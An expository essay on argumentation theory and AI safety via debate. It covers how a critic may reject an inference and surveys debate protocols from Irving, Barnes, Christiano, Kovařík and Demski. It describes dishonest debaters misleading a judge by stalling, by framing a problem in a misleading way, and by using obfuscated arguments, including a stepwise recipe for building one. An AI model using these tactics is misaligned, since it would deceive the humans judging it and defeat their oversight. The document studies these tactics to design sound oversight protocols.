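Let l again be "there is light from her window" and h "Clara is at home". The minimal argument m = ⟨{l}, l⟩ stands for accepting that there is light, and s = ⟨{l}, h⟩ is the speaker's argument. If nobody has said anything else, can a listener accept m but not s?

1. The only premise of s is l, which occurs in m, so {m} supports s.
2. {m} contains no sentence incompatible with the name of s.
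3. Nothing attacks s, so {m} defends it.
4. Weak coherence therefore requires the listener to accept s, and with it h.

She can accept both arguments or neither. She can doubt the claim about the light, but if she accepts it, she must also accept that Clara is at home. The framework therefore works well when someone doubts a reason, but poorly when they simply reject the inference drawn from it.

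The violin example makes this limit hard to see. Müller and colleagues imagine a listener who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins. She would naturally doubt that Alex is right, but they have her doubt that he made the claim at all. Their definitions require this, because if she grants that he made it, she must accept that the violin is a Stradivarius. The limit matters most when the reason is obviously true but doesn't support the conclusion. "I am wearing a red scarf, so Clara is at home" counts as an argument under their definitions, and a listener who can see the scarf must accept that Clara is at home until somebody objects.

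Objections change what she may do. The table assumes weak coherence and a listener who accepts the light.

| What the critic has put forward | What the listener may do |
|---|---|
| (a) "That is not her window." | Only accept that Clara is at home, unless she gives up the light |
| (b) "She is on holiday." | Accept that Clara is at home, accept that she is away, or suspend judgement |
| (c) "She leaves the light on when she goes out." | Accept the objection or not, but in neither case accept the speaker's argument |
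| (d) "A light is no reason to think she is at home." | The same as for (c), if the critic states it as a minimal argument |
| (e) "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it." | Accept the light, the claim and the denial of the inference together |

The rows for (c) and (d) show that a listener can reject the speaker's argument by doubting its premise, but can't defend it by doubting an attack on it. Even if she finds the story about Clara's habit far-fetched, she has to assert that Clara has no such habit to defend the argument, because an admissible set must counter every attacker, including those its holder doesn't believe. A bare rejection stated as an argument therefore still defeats the speaker automatically, even if nobody believes it.

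Reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", is defensible if the critic has an independent argument that Clara is out. Under weak coherence, the critic can accept both the premise about the light and that independent argument, and reject the speaker's argument without saying what is wrong with it. Müller and colleagues describe this as concluding that the inference must be faulty without having explicit undercutting information. A critic with no such independent argument has to withhold belief from at least one premise, even if the speaker's argument is long and every premise looks sound to her.

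The best remedy for reply (d) is again to write the general rule as a second premise. Let g be "when there is light, Clara is usually at home", and let the speaker's argument be ⟨{l, g}, h⟩. The critic can now accept l, withhold belief from g and leave open whether Clara is at home. She asserts nothing that anyone could refute, and the speaker's position, which includes g, is also coherent. Reply (e) becomes the position of someone who accepts l and h but not g. The remedy fails only for a critic who accepts both l and g and still draws no conclusion about whether Clara is at home tonight.

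Müller and colleagues concede that their notion of doubt is "very generous" and may make it hard to force anyone to accept an argument, since people can always doubt the premises. They suggest marking some sentences as common ground, which everyone would have to accept, perhaps unless somebody attacks them. That would limit what people may doubt, but it would not determine who loses when a reasonable doubt remains.

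### When an unresolved objection is enough

Courts have to decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, so they fix in advance who loses if doubt remains. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, model this rule, called the burden of persuasion, in two stages. The first labels each argument in, out or undecided, using the grounded set. The second revises the undecided labels. An undecided argument whose conclusion carries the burden becomes out if it faces a counter-argument that is in or undecided and that it doesn't outrank, or if an argument it directly builds on is not accepted.

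In one of their cases, a woman shot and killed a robber in her house. Nobody disputes that she did so intentionally, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. The first stage leaves both murder and self-defence undecided. The prosecution has the burden of showing that she did not act in self-defence, so its argument on that point is now out and the argument for self-defence is in. The court therefore acquits her.

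The burden can also fall on a defendant. In a malpractice case modelled on Italian law, a doctor has to show that she was not negligent. If it remains uncertain whether she followed the medical guidelines, she counts as negligent and is liable. The model can still leave undecided whether she followed them.

Suppose the speaker bears the burden for the claim that Clara is at home, and the critic answers that she is on holiday. If neither argument is stronger, the speaker's argument is out, which seems right. But the same rules put the critic's argument in, so it follows in the model that Clara is away. A court may have to act as if one side were right, but a friend who only wants to know where Clara is should leave the matter open.

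Doubt alone is also not enough to reject an argument under this approach. If every premise is accepted and nobody offers a counter-argument, the speaker's argument is labelled "in" after the first stage, and the burden doesn't change that. Calegari and Sartor's simplified system also doesn't distinguish rebutting from undercutting attacks, although they say the model extends to full ASPIC+.

### Conditions for rejecting an argument

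*Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the possibility of a counterclaim can be enough to reject an argument. It attaches a rejection condition, written as a logical formula or a small logic program, to each argument in a Dung framework. A set of arguments is accepted only if it is an extension in Dung's sense and its members' rejection conditions, combined with the facts about which arguments are in the set, are inconsistent, meaning that the counterclaims cannot all hold together.

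Suppose the speaker's argument has the condition q, "the lit window belongs to a neighbour". The argument fails on its own because q could be true, even though nobody has asserted it. This is close to a formal version of rejecting an argument because of what might be wrong with it.

However, if a second argument has the condition ¬q, the two arguments pass the test together because q and ¬q cannot both be true. They pass even though one of these conditions must be true, so one of the arguments faces a true counterclaim. Fichte and colleagues accept this kind of result in their example about a conference paper, where the arguments stand together because their counterclaims about a deadline contradict each other.

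Their main result is about how hard these frameworks are to compute. They study two problems: whether any extension exists, and whether some extension contains a given argument. For conflict-free, admissible, complete and stable sets (a stable set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it), the complexity of both problems depends on the conditions:

| Rejection conditions | Complexity of both problems |
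|---|---|
| Formulas that mention only the arguments themselves | NP-complete |
| Formulas with additional variables, such as q, or "tight" logic programs, which have no circular dependencies | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Disjunctive logic programs | Σ₃ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in Σ₂ᴾ involves deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and Σ₃ᴾ adds one more round of choice. Semi-stable and stage sets, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the framework as possible. For these sets, deciding whether some extension contains a given argument is one level harder in each row.

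Fichte and colleagues compare this with constrained frameworks, where an extension has to satisfy a formula instead of making one inconsistent. Such acceptance conditions do not change the complexity of Dung's framework, so rejection is harder than acceptance when the conditions contain additional variables, assuming that NP and Σ₂ᴾ differ. It is harder because showing that a formula cannot be true requires ruling out every case, while a single example shows that it can be. If the conditions mention only arguments, the chosen set already fixes the value of every variable, and rejection and acceptance are equally hard.

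### Who has to answer "why?"

In conversation, people usually express doubt by asking "why?" Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, treat this question as an attack that needs no counter-argument. Every reply in their dialogue game either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Each new move is "in" at first. An attack makes it "out", but only for as long as the attack itself stays in. So if the speaker says that Clara is at home, the critic asks why, and nobody adds anything, the claim is out. The speaker must then give an argument or retract the claim, even though the critic has committed herself to nothing.

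Once the speaker has mentioned the light, the critic can ask "why?" about that premise too. But she can't ask why the light shows that Clara is at home. To object to that inference, she needs an argument that defeats the speaker's. The game thus has the same gap as the framework of Müller and colleagues, because a critic needs an argument to doubt an inference but not to doubt a premise.

Treating doubt about an argument as a denial of its conclusion can distort what a critic says. In an example from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga grants that it has one but answers that "this does not make your car safe". Prakken formalises her answer as the claim that the car is not safe. Olga goes on to defend that claim, so the formalisation does not misrepresent her. But a critic who meant only that an airbag is weak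 evidence of safety would have to defend a claim they never made.

Other systems let the critic question the inference. Prakken reports that in Walton and Krabbe's system, anyone who gives an argument is committed to the conditional "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", and participants can challenge each other's commitments. The critic can therefore ask, "Why should Clara be at home if there is light?" This question is a better form of reply (d) than denying the conditional in the deductive model, because the question asserts nothing. Reply (e) is ruled out in what Prakken calls pure persuasion, where the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim. A critic who admits that Clara is at home can no longer dispute whether the light shows it.

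A stubborn critic can also answer every new reason with another "why?", and nothing guarantees that the dialogue ends. Van Veenen and Prakken defend this by arguing that people may learn new things during a discussion. In negotiation, however, they let someone whose offer is rejected ask why. The other party must then either withdraw from the negotiation or claim that the offer is unacceptable and defend that claim if challenged. In their example, a customer rejects a Peugeot and says that French cars are unsafe. He relies on a magazine whose reputation he can't defend, so he retracts his claim and the seller may offer French cars again.

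Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, work out when a critic owes such an answer. Their example concerns Bruce, who says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure about the phosphorus, and he asks why she doubts it. They consider three things he might want from her:

- An explanation of her doubt. Giving one always improves the discussion, but she is obliged to give it only if she has challenged a presumption, meaning something the two agreed on at the start or that people in their setting take for granted.
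- An argument that her challenge is legitimate. She owes this, too, only for a presumption.
- An argument that there is phosphorus in the tube. She owes this only if she has denied Bruce's statement, because merely challenging a statement doesn't commit anyone to its negation.

If Wilma questions the assumption that life requires phosphorus, which biologists can normally take for granted, Bruce is entitled to an explanation of her doubt. She might ask whether arsenic could replace phosphorus, without claiming that it can. Van Laar and Krabbe call a question that hints at a reason for doubt a bound challenge, and one without such a hint a pure challenge.

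These norms give a sensible answer to when an unexplained rejection should count. Nobody presumes that a red scarf shows where Clara is, so "why?" is a complete reply to that argument. But if the speaker and the critic both presume that a lit window usually means somebody is in, a critic who questions this must explain why, for example by asking, "What if Clara leaves the light on when she goes out?" This reply lies between (c) and (d). The speaker then knows what to find out, but the critic doesn't have to prove that Clara has the habit. A critic who gives reply (f) can't give such a hint. She may still withhold agreement from premises she never accepted, but she breaks the rules if she withdraws a presumption and cannot explain why.

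## AI debate by recursion on disputed claims

Van Laar and Krabbe's norms set out a critic's obligations to the other side, but an AI system trained to win will follow a norm only if breaking it lowers its score. Irving and colleagues therefore relied on scoring. In their game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner, for instance the one who said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a false answer, since both may choose the same one. The debates are a training method, and a trained system can give its answer without debating.

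"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, so the debate goes on until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns. Nobody lists everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If Alice had answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have given up on Alaska.

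### Halving a dispute until the judge can settle it

Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to explain why such short debates could settle large questions. In the analogy, the judge is a program that can only do quick calculations. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. Each further statement adds a level to this hierarchy of problem classes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

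They illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, but the true number is 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many are below 500,000. If she truthfully says 41,538, she is committed to 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob disputes that count, and Alice has to divide the upper half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

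This works because the judge can check that the two halves add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob always has a false claim to point to. With an everyday argument, the judge may not be able to check how the parts combine.

Bob also needs to expose only one flaw. In competitive debating, judges penalise a team that leaves any opposing argument unanswered. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes drawing on American policy debate, but AI debate could not adopt this rule without losing its main advantage, which is that a debate can follow a single line through a large tree of arguments.

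The one-flaw rule suits proofs, which a single false step can ruin, better than it suits arguments from several weak signs. If the speaker mentions the light, a bicycle outside and music from upstairs, and the bicycle turns out to be a neighbour's, she still has two signs that Clara is at home. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They say this needs testing because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

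They also expected some debates to end at an inference. In one of their examples, the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to four short statements about "functors" and "adjoints". Both accept the first three, but Alice denies the fourth. The judge can see that the fourth follows from the others without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't reject any of the first three, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

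### Why free-text debate failed

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested the game on people in the second half of 2019. Experts took the place of the AI systems, and one of them always defended a wrong answer. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges without the experts' knowledge to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

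At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer it with another. When an honest debater asked about an iceberg of uneven density, the dishonest one stalled by asking what it meant for the density to vary and adding a question of his own.

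Beth Barnes, who worked on the trials, explained in a 2021 interview with Filan why more careful reading would not have solved this. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to investigate. Because the debaters do know, the rules should use their knowledge.

The dishonest debaters also used a subtler method, breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who could only attack the framework seemed to do worse than one who had first presented her own case.

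Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team mostly tested the rules on its own members and changed them whenever a debate went wrong. The trials are good evidence that these tricks can work on people, but they don't show how often the tricks work.

### Objections, concessions and recursion

The team replaced free text with rounds, each of which follows the same steps:

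1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims each. A position and its supporting claims may take up 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater may object to the other's argument. An objection can target a particular claim or the argument's overall structure.
3. The debater who receives an objection concedes or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
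4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, to make the test harder.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides whether the claim now in dispute is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

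Reply (d), "A light is no reason to think she is at home", objects to the argument's structure. It won automatically in Dung's framework and in ASPIC+, but here the speaker can challenge it. If he does, the critic must support her position with claims about why the light is no reason, and the speaker must support his with claims about why it is one. This treats an unexplained rejection fairly, because the critic can't win by refusing to explain herself, and a speaker who argues from his red scarf can't win just because nobody has explained what is wrong with that.

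The rules are less convincing about concessions. They require the judge to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded, but Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater may concede for tactical reasons. An honest debater gains by challenging an objection only if she is more likely to win that dispute than to win with the objection conceded.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that by December 2020 the rules had changed to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where to recurse, which means continuing the debate on one disputed part. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers the lost points when she exposes it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points by searching an argument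 that contains no mistake.

### True claims with a misleading implication

An argument can consist entirely of true claims and still support a false answer. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. An honest debater who has to pick one claim to dispute can't find a false one.

An example adapted from the 2019 rules shows this. A dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He supports his total with two claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both claims are true, but he has counted 5 twice. The critic can't dispute either count, so she has to object that together they don't establish the total. The 2019 rules allow this as an objection to the overall structure.

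The argument about Clara can mislead in the same way. Suppose Clara is out, but the speaker argues that she is at home because there is light from her window and most people switch off their lights when they go out. Both claims are true, but Clara leaves her lights on. A critic who can object to the argument only by disputing a claim can either deny something true and lose, or let the argument stand. The critic may also have a separate argument that Clara is out, but that would not show what is wrong with the speaker's argument. Van Veenen and Prakken's dialogue game had a similar gap.

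To fix this, Barnes and Christiano add a question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The critic can accept both of the speaker's claims and recurse on this question instead.

| Question in the round | Speaker | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Is there light from Clara's window? | Yes | Yes |
| Do most people switch off their lights when they go out? | Yes | Yes |
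| Given these answers, which answer about Clara is better? | She is at home | She is out |

In the next round, the critic can claim that Clara leaves the light on when she goes out, and that a light is therefore equally likely whether she is in or out. This is reply (c), and it gives the debaters a factual question to argue about, whether Clara has this habit. Like the name of a rule in ASPIC+, the added question gives the critic something to deny other than the reason or the claim. It also covers cases that ASPIC+ excluded. Every round contains the question, even if nobody has named the inference, so a critic can use it against a mistaken proof step that its author presents as strict.

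### What the judge must then decide

The added question has two possible meanings. The first is which answer the speaker's claims favour by themselves. This reading works for the double-counted prime and the red scarf, but it gives the wrong result here. A light and a general custom of switching off lights do favour the answer that Clara is at home, and the critic's objection depends on a fact that the speaker left out.

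The added question could instead ask which answer is better overall, taking the speaker's claims as true. The critic could then bring in Clara's habit, but could also bring in reply (b), "She is on holiday", and win without showing anything wrong with the inference from the light. The added question would be almost as broad as the original one. Barnes and Christiano seem to intend something like this, since they want the honest debater to argue why the implication is misleading, which will often require new facts. On this reading, the question covers three of the conditions that Apothéloz and colleagues separated, relevance, orientation and completeness, and a win doesn't show which of them failed.

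Each further round also adds a question of this kind. In the round about Clara's habit, the judge has to decide whether the habit really makes the light worthless as evidence. However long the debate, the judge has to assess at least one inference without further help, but recursion can make that inference smaller. Seeing that a sign is no evidence if it appears equally often whether a claim is true or false is easier than deciding what a particular light shows about a particular person. A judge who can't see even that will get no further help from the protocol.

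After reply (c), the correct verdict is that the claim is open, but the table has only "at home" and "out". Barnes and Christiano let debaters give probabilities, which helps and is an improvement on ASPIC+, where undercutting is all or nothing. Suppose that before anyone saw the light, Clara was equally likely to be at home or out. The speaker can say that she is at home with 90 percent probability. If she leaves the light on as often when she is out as when she is in, the critic can say 50 percent. If she leaves it on half the times she goes out, the critic can say 64 percent.

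Probabilities need a different way of scoring. If an event has a 98 percent chance and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, he looks better than an honest one 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. The dishonest debater gains a factor of only 1.02 when the event happens, while the honest one gains a factor of 200 when it doesn't. Over a hundred such questions, the dishonest debater's 98 small gains multiply to about seven, and the honest debater's two large gains multiply to 40,000.

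Reply (e), "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it", still has no place in the table, because both debaters would give the same answer. Barnes and Christiano chose to compare answers partly because it is often unclear whether a sentence is true, as with "The King of France is bald". But comparing answers doesn't reveal when the argument for the better answer is bad. For the inference to be checked, somebody has to make it the subject of the debate by asking, "Does the light show that Clara is at home?" Likewise, in the social science project, the question would have to be whether the analysis supports the conclusion.

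The 2019 rules can express reply (e), because the judge compares the speaker's argument with and without the objection. But whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the speaker would lose even though Clara is at home. This may be acceptable for a training method, since a debater who loses this way should learn to mention the doorbell instead of the light. However, the result of a single debate does not settle whether Clara is at home. Barnes similarly told Filan that a transcript is convincing only to someone who assumes that all the unchallenged answers are correct.

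### Cross-examination

Ambiguity lets a debater escape both kinds of objection. Suppose Clara rents a room in a large house, and the debater says that there is light from "her window". If the critic disputes this, the debater explains that he meant any window of the house, and one of those is lit. If the critic accepts it but disputes the inference, the debater explains that he meant the window of her own room, where a light would be good evidence. No single meaning of "her window" makes his reason both true and good support for the claim.

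In the trials, the ambiguous phrase was "the iceberg", which might or might not include the air bubble. Barnes and colleagues solve this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when the debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction; otherwise, the opponent knows whether to attack the reason or the inference. In debates between humans, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement can stand in for the copy.

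### Are argumentation frameworks relevant to AI debate?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate. They considered drawing on the literature on Dung's argumentation frameworks but found it "less relevant" for two reasons. It focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, in which, as they put it, people can retract claims. It also takes the language and structure of arguments as given, whereas they wanted to connect arguments to a model of the world.

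The first reason is weak. Reasoning is non-monotonic when new information can overturn a conclusion, and the judge in the vacation debate changes conclusion after almost every statement. Irving and colleagues instead penalise a debater for abandoning her answer. Dung's frameworks have no such move, because an attacked argument stays in the graph and only its status changes. Kovařík and Carey also recommend Prakken's 2006 survey of persuasion dialogues as particularly suitable for their purposes, although participants in such dialogues can retract claims.

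Their second reason is much better. A graph can show that nobody has answered the argument from the light, but not whether Clara is at home. Kovařík and Carey want to measure how far the winning answer is from the truth, so their model must contain the truth. ASPIC+ specifies the structure of arguments, but it doesn't compare accepted conclusions with the facts either.

However, their own model, which they call feature debate, cannot represent disputes about inferences. In this model, the world is a list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature each. The judge updates on each value as an ideal probabilistic reasoner would, except that he ignores why the debater chose to reveal it. A critic who would give reply (c) reveals Clara's habit, and the judge corrects his estimate. A critic who would give reply (d) has no feature to reveal, but she doesn't need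 one because this judge already knows how much evidence a light provides.

Debaters can still mislead this judge by leaving things out. If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, either one can reveal every feature that matters, and the debate gives the correct answer. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible.

A dishonest debater can also waste the judge's time. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, she reveals an unlikely problem with the right answer, and her opponent has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that removes it. Clara's habit and the electricity bill that made her give it up are such a pair. The argument about the bill restores the speaker's argument in Dung's framework, but in feature debate it also takes up one of his turns. With enough such pairs, the dishonest debater can use up all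 her opponent's turns.

Kovařík and Carey obtain especially favourable results when every feature is independent evidence. The features' effects on the odds then multiply, and each debater reveals the strongest evidence for his side. This assumption makes the debates easy to analyse, but it excludes undercutting attacks, because no feature can change the strength of another. Clara's habit would have no effect on the odds, since by itself it is no evidence of where she is, and the light would remain as good a sign as before.

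The two authors regard feature debate as a toy model. They suggest letting debaters make high-level claims, with rules like Prakken's for what each claim commits a debater to. They also suggest representing the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them. An argument in that network would still be a claim about a variable's value, so a critic still could not dispute a link. They also mention debating whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. The same worry applies to Barnes and Christiano's added question.

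### Debate without decomposition

The recursive protocols depend on factored cognition, the idea that people can handle a hard question by breaking it into small ones. But Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) argues that disagreements between people almost never fit a map of premises and conclusions. Arguments from AI systems trained to present them in parts might fit better. Abram Demski argues in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate could work without factored cognition.

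Demski assumes instead that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that would convince the judge that the argument is bad. A bad defeater has a defeater too, and so on. He thinks this assumption is plausible because it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could explain why.

In his example, someone who has found a hundred dollars asks what to do with it. One system proposes buying a kitten. The other objects that the next apartment may not allow pets and recommends bringing donuts to work. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody were going to answer it. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive objection, and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes loses no further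 points.

Making the penalty larger than the reward should discourage lying. Suppose a losing debater considers a dishonest reply that would temporarily convince the judge, and the debate ends after each turn with probability p. The reply gains one point immediately, but if the debate continues, the opponent refutes it and the debater incurs the penalty. With a penalty of one point, the expected result is 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying is always advantageous. With a penalty of two, it is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

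A defeater can target any part of an argument or the whole of it, so a debater can object that "those claims are true, but they give the wrong impression" without an added question. In this respect the game resembles Dung's framework. But an objection earns points only if the judge finds it decisive, so a bare rejection doesn't win automatically. The judge therefore has to assess every objection as a whole. Demski says his argument supports only NP, not PSPACE, because the judge checks the proposed answer himself and the debate mainly protects him from manipulation.

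In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of factored cognition. In the strong version, people must find the decomposition themselves, while in the weak version they only have to check one that somebody else has found. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak version, since the AI systems find the decomposition. He also objected that if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing defeater, no scoring rule can distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski conceded that the benefit of his unequal scoring depends on odd assumptions under which debate looks doomed anyway, so the case for the scoring rule failed. Shah conceded that Demski's assumption about defeaters doesn't seem to imply even weak factored cognition, which left open the possibility of debate without decomposition.

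Debate by recursion on disputed claims works only if the debaters can find the defeaters. Under Demski's assumption, a critic who gives reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", has missed an explanation that exists. If the argument is obfuscated, finding that explanation may take more computation than either debater has.

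## Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

In the trials that produced the rules for structured debate, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can then give only reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what." The rules do not solve this problem. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they used.

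In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three other conditions hold:

- A few faulty steps are enough to ruin the argument.
- The argument is so long that a judge who checks steps at random will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows which steps are faulty, so the honest debater can say only that each has a small chance of being wrong.

### A number that nobody can factor

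Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody had publicly factored it by 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. The record was RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits instead of 2,048. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two factors, which Weis found in September with the AI model Claude. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that somebody had cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported no public evidence for it.

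It is much easier to show that a number is composite than to find its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can quickly show in a similar way that RSA-2048 is composite.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 is prime. The honest debater says that it is not, reports the result of such a test, and proves in two steps that the test is reliable. A certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never mistakes a prime for a composite number. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so he picks some number X below the square root and makes two claims:

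1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Exactly one of these claims is false, because only one of the two prime factors is below the square root. If he chooses X well, each claim is 50 percent likely to be true. A debater who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

In Barnes and Christiano's own version, the second claim covers every prime factor above X. This makes the argument too easy to answer, because the honest debater can identify a false claim without factoring the number. One factor lies below the number's square root and the other above it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. Restricting both claims to factors below the square root fixes this.

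The honest debater can now only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can likewise say he is sure that some step in her proof fails, though he doesn't know which. If the judge checks a few steps, they will always be correct in the honest proof and almost always correct in the dishonest argument.

She could break this tie by convincing the judge that anyone looking for a mistake in her proof would have found it. Barnes and Christiano think she might manage that here, since checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. An expert may know an answer from solving many similar problems, but a layperson needs an argument in small steps, which may not follow the expert's reasoning. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, each had about thirty parts before it was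 half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a part to side with the honest debater.

### What separate doubts leave out

If someone asks the honest debater about the two claims one at a time, she has to give each a probability of 50 percent. A judge who treats the claims as independent will conclude that there is a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both are true, even though the debater knows that they cannot both be true.

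| | If the claims were independent | What the honest debater knows |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 25% | 0% |
| Only the first is true | 25% | 50% |
| Only the second is true | 25% | 50% |
| Both are false | 25% | 0% |

Each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true in both columns, so a list of separate doubts about the claims cannot distinguish the columns. Here, reply (f) gives more information than such a list, though it can sound like a vaguer version of it.

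Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of dependent answers. To address it, they have both debaters answer each question assuming that the arguer's previous answers are correct. The honest debater then says that the first claim is 50 percent likely, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't find the flaw. In an argument of 100 steps, she would say that the last step is certainly wrong if the other 99 are right, but a judge who checks the last step by itself will probably find nothing wrong with it.

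Long arguments make the loss of information worse. If 100 steps are independent and each is 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. But a critic who knows that exactly one step is wrong, and has no idea which, would also give each step a 99 percent chance of being correct. Someone who sees only these estimates therefore can't tell whether the argument has a 37 percent chance of being sound or certainly contains an error.

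Checking at random doesn't help much either. A judge who checks k of n steps finds a single flaw with probability k/n, so a judge who checks 10 steps of a 100-step argument finds it one time in ten. Recursion normally saves work because the critic knows which half of the argument to pursue. If she has to guess at each split, she reaches the one faulty step out of 1,024 in only one debate in 1,024.

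Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. The result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial-time calculations, the analogous class of problems is MA. Answers to these problems have a short proof that a fast randomised procedure can check, so the debaters could write out the whole proof.

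### How to build an obfuscated argument

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, or even that there is one. He can follow a recipe:

1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might say it.
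4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defend both of these points in the same way.

If the subclaim is certain to be true when an answer is right, a judge who accepts it should double the odds that the answer is right. Accepting ten such independent subclaims would multiply the odds by about a thousand. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something that happens to be true or has collected many false but useful assumptions.

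Barnes and Christiano also give a version in classical logic. Let F be the false claim and A any statement that is 50 percent likely to be true. The debater asserts A and A → F. Either A is false, or A is true and A → F is false because it has a true condition and a false consequence. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and asserts B → A and (B → A) → A. He defends A → F in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

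The difficulty here depends largely on the classical "if". Suppose Clara is out, and let A be "this coin landed heads", about a coin neither debater has seen. The critic cannot tell whether A or "if A, Clara is at home" is false. But she can give reply (d) and say that the coin is no reason to think Clara is at home, which is a good objection however the coin landed. So a critic who can reject an inference instead of denying a conditional knows exactly where this argument fails. The general recipe avoids such an easy answer by requiring subclaims that are relevant and sound honest.

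### How prover-estimator debate works

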